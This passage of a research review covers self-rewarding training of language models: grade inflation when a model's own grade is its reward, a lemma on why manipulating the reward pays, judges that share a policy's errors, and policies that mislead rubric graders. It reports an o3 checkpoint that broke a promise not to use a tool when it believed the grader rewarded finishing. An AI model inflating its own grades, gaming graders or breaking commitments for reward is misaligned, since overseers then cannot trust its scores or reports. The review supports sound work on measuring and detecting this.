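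The other two tasks have clear right answers. The gap on these tasks was near zero or negative when the reward ignored the grade, so the models showed little sign of overconfidence. When the grade was the reward, the gap on film reviews was about 0.20. This is better evidence that rewarding a grade inflates it, because the result doesn't depend on ROUGE.

Africa and Ting suggest that inflation was greatest on summarization because the task is ambiguous. A simpler explanation is that the gap can't exceed 1 minus measured quality. With quality at 0.05, the gap could reach 0.95. If a model classified 80% of film reviews correctly, the gap would be only 0.20 even if it gave itself perfect scores.

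### Why the top grade always pays

Africa and Ting also prove a dominance lemma about when manipulating the reward is the best strategy. They assume that rewards run from 0 to 1, that some action always earns a reward of 1, and that honest work earns at most r < 1 on average. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, so a reward of 1 at every future step is worth γ / (1 − γ) now.

value of manipulating = 1 + γ / (1 − γ)
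value of honest work ≤ r + γ / (1 − γ)

The difference is at least 1 − r, which is always positive. If honest work earns at most 0.2, manipulation is worth at least 0.8 more, whatever weight future rewards are given.

When the grade is the reward, the manipulating action is to give a grade of 1. A good answer and nonsense get the same reward if both are graded 1, so the reward favors neither. The lemma therefore doesn't imply that the answers must get worse. This fits the results for Mistral, which inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got about 75% of the problems right.

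The lemma describes the best possible strategy but doesn't establish that a model will learn it in training. A model can easily learn to give itself top grades, because training reinforces high scores after the model has written them by chance a few times. More complicated forms of manipulation could take much longer to appear.

### Mistakes that the writer and the judge share

A model that judges its own writing may miss its own mistakes. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, studied this without changing any weights. They gave 23 personal essays from college applications to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In each of five rounds, the same model scored an essay and suggested improvements, then rewrote it.

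The researchers let each role see either one or three previous revisions from the earlier exchange. The four combinations gave 92 revision histories per model. Human raters with a background in the humanities scored the essays out of ten, using the same criteria as the judge. Three people rated each essay, and no rater saw two versions from the same history, so they couldn't reward an essay for improving.

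GPT-3.5 scored the original essays about as people did, but its scores for the revisions rose well above the human ratings, which fell at the end. Both sets of scores showed steady improvement only in grammar and punctuation. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but the human ratings rose in the later revisions, so the two didn't move in opposite directions.

Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and the judge rely on the same shortcuts because they are the same model. But when GPT-3.5 scored each essay without the earlier exchange, its scores stayed close to the human ratings. Using the same model for both roles therefore wasn't enough to inflate the scores, and the earlier exchange also had to be in the judge's context.

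The most important factor was whether the two roles saw the same number of revisions. The scores clearly diverged from the human ratings when both saw one revision or both saw three, and the divergence was larger with three. When one role saw more than the other, the difference from the human ratings was not statistically significant. However, each combination included only 23 histories, so a smaller effect could have gone undetected.

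The essay experiment shows that scores can inflate without training. But in most self-rewarding training, the judge sees only the prompt and the answer, as did the GPT-3.5 judge whose scores stayed close to people's, so a shared conversation can't explain inflation there.

Zhou tested a different explanation, that seeing an answer makes the judge more likely to accept it. Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when prompted to solve each math problem independently before judging. When it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, it accepted 1.2%, even though the answer it was judging remained in view. The test used 128 questions, so 1.2% is about one wrong answer.

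The judge wrote the correct answer 97% of the time when it had to commit to one first, so a lack of math ability doesn't explain why it missed the errors. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar effect, with the difference between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers rising from 8 to 91 percentage points.

Zhou derives a limit that shows whether a judge is really working independently. Suppose a judge solves the problem on its own and accepts only answers that match. It can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself:

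false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's accuracy on those problems

Qwen3-4B solves 93% of the problems on its own, so its false-positive rate should be at most 7% if it follows the instruction to solve them independently. Its rate under the first prompt was 71.9%, about ten times that, so it can't have been following the instruction.

Zhou also trained the policy with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Over three training runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the self-favoring gap could hardly grow. However, the policy's accuracy at math barely changed.

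The method works only if the judge can do the task. Zhou had judges write their own solution to each coding problem before choosing among 16 programs. The gap fell from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge but rose from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also requires answers that can be compared directly, so it wouldn't work for essays without major changes.

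Familiarity might also lead a model to overrate its own writing, since a model usually assigns high probability to text it wrote. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by grouping outputs by how predictable they were to each judge. Even among the most predictable outputs, judges still favored their own, clearly on coding problems and only slightly on health questions, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. The preference was stronger for outputs that a judge recognized as its own, although this doesn't prove that recognition caused the preference.

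### What does training change directly?

Whether a generous grade pays off depends on what the loop trains.

| What training changes directly | Effect of a more generous grade |
|---|---|
| Answers only | None if every answer gets the same bonus; ties at the maximum leave nothing to train on |
| Answers and judgments | The generous judgment can win a comparison and become a training example |
| Answers and the grade that serves as the reward | The reward goes up immediately |

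The dominance lemma doesn't apply to the loop Yuan and colleagues used, which after the initial fine-tuning trains the model only on answers. If the model gave every answer a 5, it wouldn't earn the maximum reward, because there would be no preference pairs to train on.

Wu and colleagues also train on judgments, but their loop rewards generous scoring only because the meta-judge favors higher scores. A meta-judge that favored strict judgments would lower the scores.

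In Africa and Ting's experiment, the grade is the reward, so a higher grade directly means a higher reward. The resulting inflation doesn't prove that scores would inflate in the loop used by Yuan and colleagues, and it gives little evidence of how large the effect would be in a loop with a meta-judge.

But training only on answers doesn't prevent inflation. In Zhou's math experiment, which also used preference pairs of answers, the policy learned to write wrong answers that even the untrained judge accepted.

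A cross-scoring table would distinguish this kind of inflation from a habit of giving high grades. Having the trained models grade old answers would show how far that habit extends beyond the answers written in training, but Africa and Ting didn't do this.

### A proof that self-rewarding converges

One theoretical paper, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), seems to point the other way. It proves that repeated self-rewarding training becomes stable even if the starting model is poor. But the reward in the proof is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to its own answer, not a score it gives after reading the answer with a judging prompt.

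The proof tracks a quantity called the policy condition number:

κ = average over prompts of 1 / (probability of the model's likeliest answer)

If the likeliest answer has a probability of 25% for every prompt, κ is 4. If that probability is 90%, κ is 1.11. A high κ means the model spreads its probability over many answers. Fu and colleagues show that a single round can fail when κ is high compared with the number of training examples, but that the influence of its starting value shrinks exponentially over later rounds.

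Their main theorem limits the share of prompts for which the final model is still unsure of its likeliest answer. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is:

1 / (γ δ √n) × [ 1 / √c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1) / 2) ]

Here n is the number of examples per round, T is the number of rounds, and κ₀ is the starting condition number. The model counts as unsure about a prompt if its most likely answer has a probability of at most 1 − δ. The lowest probability of the most likely answer to any prompt during training is c, and γ measures how far ahead of the runner-up the most likely answer is. Only the second term in the brackets depends on the starting model, and it shrinks as T grows.

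The model can converge on a wrong answer because the theorem doesn't depend on whether the model's most likely answer matches an answer key or people's ratings. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer to a question 60% of the time, the correct answer 30% and another wrong answer 10%. In an idealized update with β set to 1, training squares each probability and then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

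| | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main wrong answer | 60% | 78% | 94% |
| Correct answer | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Average self-assigned reward | −0.90 | −0.59 | −0.23 |

The reward rises toward its maximum of zero while accuracy falls from 30% to 6%. If the most likely answer had been correct, accuracy would have risen. A model that gave the same answer to every question with near certainty would also satisfy the theorem.

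Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds aim at internal consistency rather than an external preference. Their result can help explain why training stabilizes and why a weak start matters less over time. It gives no reason to expect external scores to rise with the model's own, and it doesn't cover a judge that scores out of five.

### Would larger models inflate their grades?

Africa and Ting trained models with seven and eight billion parameters. They caution that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when the reward doesn't depend on them, for example because it predicts that the grades will influence whether people deploy it, but their experiment couldn't test this.

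Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, provide indirect evidence from a much more capable model. They define reward-seeking as a model's tendency to base its behavior on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward hacking, by contrast, can be a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult software tests, and doesn't require any belief about the grader.

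The researchers took checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that didn't include safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it.

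The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often each copy broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's behavior depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. On coding-style questions, the model's tendency to side with the grader also grew during training, while its preferences between other parties, such as users and developers, changed much less. These results come from a single training run, and the documents may have affected the checkpoints in unintended ways.

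These results are only indirect evidence about larger models, because the grader was a separate process and the models never scored their own answers. They make it more plausible that a capable model would inflate its grades if it believed high grades were rewarded, but they don't show that it would or how large the self-favoring gap would be. A direct test could repeat the Honest condition with a larger model, fine-tuning one copy to believe its grades affect its reward and another to believe they don't.

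## Can the external judge be trusted?

The self-favoring gap is only as accurate as the external scores used to measure it. The gap will look too small or disappear if the external judge makes the same mistakes as the model, and it will look too large if the judge is too strict.

Zhou's math experiment allows a direct check because it has an answer key. After Qwen3-4B had trained on its own verdicts, Zhou had several other models judge its answers to the full test set. The table shows how many wrong answers each rater accepted before and after that training, and the gap that researchers would have found by using that rater's pass rate as the external score. (The gaps are calculated from the error rates in one training run and the average accuracy across three.)

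| External rater | Wrong answers accepted | Gap before | Gap after | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | none | 51 points | 72 points | +21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 57% | 18 points | 33 points | +15 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% → 92% | −9 points | −1 point | +8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% → 77% | 7 points | 12 points | +5 |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 44% → 55% | 21 points | 35 points | +14 |

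With Gemma as the external judge, the model would seem to score its answers fairly after training, even though it accepted about 92% of them and only 20% were correct. Measuring drift instead of the gap doesn't solve the problem, because the judges' biases didn't stay constant. All the judges accepted more wrong answers after the policy was trained, although their weights hadn't changed.

Training seems to have created many of these shared mistakes. Of the 255 wrong answers that judges from all three model families newly accepted after training, 117 were on questions where no judge had accepted the policy's earlier answer.

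### Why adding similar judges helps so little

A unanimous vote among three judges was barely stricter than Llama alone, even though it should filter out mistakes that only one judge makes. After training, Llama accepted 57% of the wrong answers. Qwen and Gemma also accepted nearly all of these, so requiring all three to agree lowered the rate only to 55%. Over three training runs, the unanimous vote accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers.

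Zhou explains this with a shared signal: all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If q₁(s) is the probability that judge 1 accepts a wrong answer with plausibility s, the false-positive rate of a unanimous vote is:

average of q₁(s) × q₂(s) × q₃(s) ≥ FPR₁ × FPR₂ × FPR₃

The right-hand side is the rate we would see if the judges' mistakes were independent. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 90% of those and 10% of the others. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers. If their mistakes were independent, three judges would all accept 12.5% of wrong answers, and ten judges would all accept 0.1%. Because plausibility influences every judge, all three accept 36.5%, and all ten accept 17%. If training makes 90% of wrong answers plausible, all three judges accept 66%.

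The argument assumes that a single signal drives all the judges, that greater plausibility never makes a judge less likely to accept an answer, and that the judges' remaining errors are independent. The vote does even worse than the formula implies if those errors tend to coincide, but it can do better if the judges have different blind spots.

Extra judges can still help under this inequality, since the product on the right can be very small. In Zhou's coding experiment, before any training, three judges unanimously accepted 16% of wrong programs. That was 2.4 times the rate expected if their mistakes were independent, but well below the 26% that the best single judge accepted.

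The vote gave less protection once it became the training reward. In the math experiment, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3 14B, which had no part in that reward, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%. Keeping a judge out of training doesn't guarantee that it will catch the wrong answers the policy has learned to produce.

### Graders with a rubric and graders without one

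Two studies from 2026 test external judges used to train a separate policy model. They don't measure the self-favoring gap, but the same problems could occur in a self-rewarding loop.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria, and the reward depended on which criteria a grader judged the answer to meet. Separate runs used GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but its scores didn't affect training.

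With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and then leveled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of the grader's newly credited criteria that all three panel judges rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

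A rising share doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes, because it also rises when real improvements run out. But the policy trained with the weak grader also declined on HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They often credited a criterion that asked for two things when the answer contained only one. They also gave credit when the answer only implied a claim or was merely on the right general topic.

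Even with a better grader, the same judges could support opposite conclusions about whether training had worked, depending on whether they used the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical policy trained with the strong grader against the original model. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

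The rubrics were probably part of the reason. About 90% of their weight was for including something, and only 9% was for passing accuracy checks or leaving things out. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. They also became longer and contained more incorrect claims.

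On individual criteria, the panel agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other. That comparison didn't cover overall preferences, so it isn't certain which overall verdict people would agree with. The researchers also ran each training setup only once.

### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that doesn't require an outside judge. The current policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how likely the same policy would be to write those answers with and without the rubric:

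signal = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

If the averages are −0.50 and −0.40, the signal is −0.10, so a typical token is about 10% less likely without the rubric. As the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it, the signal rises toward zero. The researchers call this difference the self-internalization gap, which is unrelated to the self-favoring gap.

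Within each of the four main runs, the signal correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97. Two quantities that both rise during training can easily correlate highly, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. The signal always peaked within 100 steps of the panel's scores. With the weak grader, both peaked partway through training, while the training reward was highest at or near the end. Researchers could therefore have used the signal to decide when to stop training.

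Researchers can't use the signal to detect a bad rubric. With the strong grader, the signal kept improving until the end, even on the medical questions, where the panel judging without the rubric preferred the original model. Researchers also can't subtract the signal from the model's self-assigned scores to get a gap, because it isn't a quality score.

Researchers can also study these failures by creating them deliberately. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that adds known biases to a grader to see how they lead to reward hacking. Because the biases are known, researchers can check whether a detection method finds them.

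### A strong judge can also be misled

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that score directly, using both kinds to train policies. All the judges were Qwen3 models fine-tuned on ratings from GPT-OSS-120B, which also evaluated the trained policies.

When the judges scored directly, the training reward kept rising while the scores from GPT-OSS-120B eventually fell. Policies trained with the reasoning judges scored well with GPT-OSS-120B and on public benchmarks, but partly by misleading the judges. Researchers relying on GPT-OSS-120B alone could have mistaken these high scores for real improvement.

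GPT-OSS-120B also wasn't independent of the training. The reasoning judges were trained on its reasoning as well as its scores, and Liu and colleagues found that they needed the reasoning to succeed. A policy that scores well with such a judge may therefore also score well with GPT-OSS-120B. Ideally, the external judge for a self-rewarding loop should have no role in training the model to judge.

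A judge can become less accurate as the answers it evaluates change, even without any attempt to mislead it. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on math answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Each test pair contained one correct and one wrong answer by the same model. In all nine combinations of judge and training method, accuracy was 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on the stronger models' answers. Training on the stronger models' answers instead raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

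If researchers replace an outdated judge, the new one should rescore the answers from every round, including round 0.

### Are human ratings more reliable?

Human raters also disagree and make mistakes. In *Play Favorites*, three trained people rated each of 5,364 answers. The average Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was only 0.28, yet all three raters gave the same rating 81% of the time. Alpha can be low despite frequent agreement when most answers get similar scores, because raters would then often agree by chance.

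Random disagreement matters most in small samples. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of how models respond to misinformation, two people graded 60 replies on a three-point scale and disagreed on 18. One of the project's three graders was an author, but none of the three knew which experimental condition a reply came from. Such blinding is especially important when authors grade, because they may expect a particular result.

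Shared preferences are a more serious problem, since collecting more ratings doesn't remove them. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators treated dense answers with many references as better, even when the references weren't credible or relevant. They also sometimes missed factual errors in answers that were fluent and seemed complete. Earlier research that Zhou cites also found that people sometimes prefer convincing answers to correct ones. If a policy learns to write such answers, human ratings can rise along with the scores it gives itself and hide the growing gap.

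People may also lack the skill or time to find errors in specialized work. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) rechecked 108 passages that crowdworkers had marked, for example as factual errors, and counted only 45.3% of the marks as correct. The figure for language models was similar, at 49.5%, even though the crowdworkers had passed a qualification task.

Judge models are not a safe replacement for experts in medicine. In *CLExEval* (2026), which evaluates clinical reasoning, GPT-4o-mini gave passing scores to nearly half of the answers classed as consensus failures.

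People and models seem to miss different errors, so it is useful to have ratings from both. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) asked people and language models to rate the logic of comments, some of which contained fallacies. People were relatively lenient toward hasty generalizations and false dilemmas, while models gave their highest ratings to appeals to nature and tradition. Information about who had written a comment also influenced people more than it did the models. Researchers should report the two sets of ratings separately, because averaging them would hide these differences. In the meta-judge experiment, for instance, the judge's agreement with GPT-4 rose while its agreement with people ended at its starting level.

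### Measuring self-bias against a better standard

To measure self-preference, researchers have to establish which answers are equally good. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) uses human annotators' judgments as the standard. Later studies use several methods.

*Play Favorites* uses its human ratings to measure quality in its regression. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the human ratings with scores from models outside the judge's family.

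Noisy human ratings can distort these estimates. Suppose random error makes up half the variance in human scores among answers by the same model. The regression then accounts for only about half of any real difference in quality. If a judge's own answers are 0.2 points better than the others and it scores them 0.2 points higher, about 0.1 points will look like self-bias. If its answers are worse, the regression will underestimate its self-bias.

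Answer keys avoid this noise. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, but much of this preference was justified because their answers were better. Unjustified preference persisted mainly on questions the judge had answered poorly.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* used software to check the answers that the models judged. On coding problems, GPT-5 overlooked failures in its own answers at about 20 times the rate it did in unrelated models' answers, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. A judge can therefore be very accurate overall while its few mistakes strongly favor its own work.

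For medical conversations, which had no answer key, the same researchers used a majority vote of judges from five model families. GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points higher than this vote did. The vote probably understates self-bias, since it includes a judge from each family being tested. On tasks with an answer key, this kind of vote reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because the question is hard. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* controls for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. On translation, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average 42.4% chance of winning, 3.1 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control, though the rest would still count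 toward a self-favoring gap.

For the subjective tasks in that study, the labels marking answers as inferior came from other models. *Beyond the Surface* likewise uses GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as its "gold" judges. These labels rule out direct self-preference, but they can still contain mistakes that the judges share with the tested model.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* holds answer quality constant by having eight models judge the same answers to 620 clinical questions. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher, out of eight, than the other judges did. As with Opus in the medical conversations, ranks and scores could show opposite biases. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.2 places higher than the other judges did but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. The physician review is still incomplete, so we don't yet know which judges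 are closest to expert opinion.

Judges can favor their own answers without being told who wrote them. In that study, revealing the models' names slightly reduced self-preference, by 0.09 places. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference when authorship was hidden. When work was labeled, judges gave higher scores to work labeled as their own and lower scores to work labeled as another's, whoever had produced it. The judges rated selections rather than written answers, so writing style couldn't reveal the source, which may explain the different result.

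### What each external score can detect

| External score | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Wrong final answers, however convincing | Poor explanations, or faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Human ratings | Whether people find answers useful, and some errors that models overlook | Errors in specialized or persuasive answers, and small changes in small samples |
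| One outside judge model | Answers that fool only the policy's own judge | Errors that look plausible to both models |
| Panel from several model families | Mistakes specific to one family | Errors that look plausible to every judge |
| Judge with a rubric | Missing content that the rubric asks for | Faults that the rubric doesn't mention |
| Judge without a rubric | A decline in overall quality | Specific omissions, and quality that its own preferences obscure |

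Researchers can check whether an external judge is becoming less reliable by measuring its error rates in every round on a small set of the policy's answers already known to be correct or incorrect. In the math experiment, this check would have revealed Gemma's rising error rate, even though the gap measured with Gemma was close to zero. For open-ended tasks, experts would need to verify the answers in detail, since a quick overall rating could miss the same errors that the judge misses.
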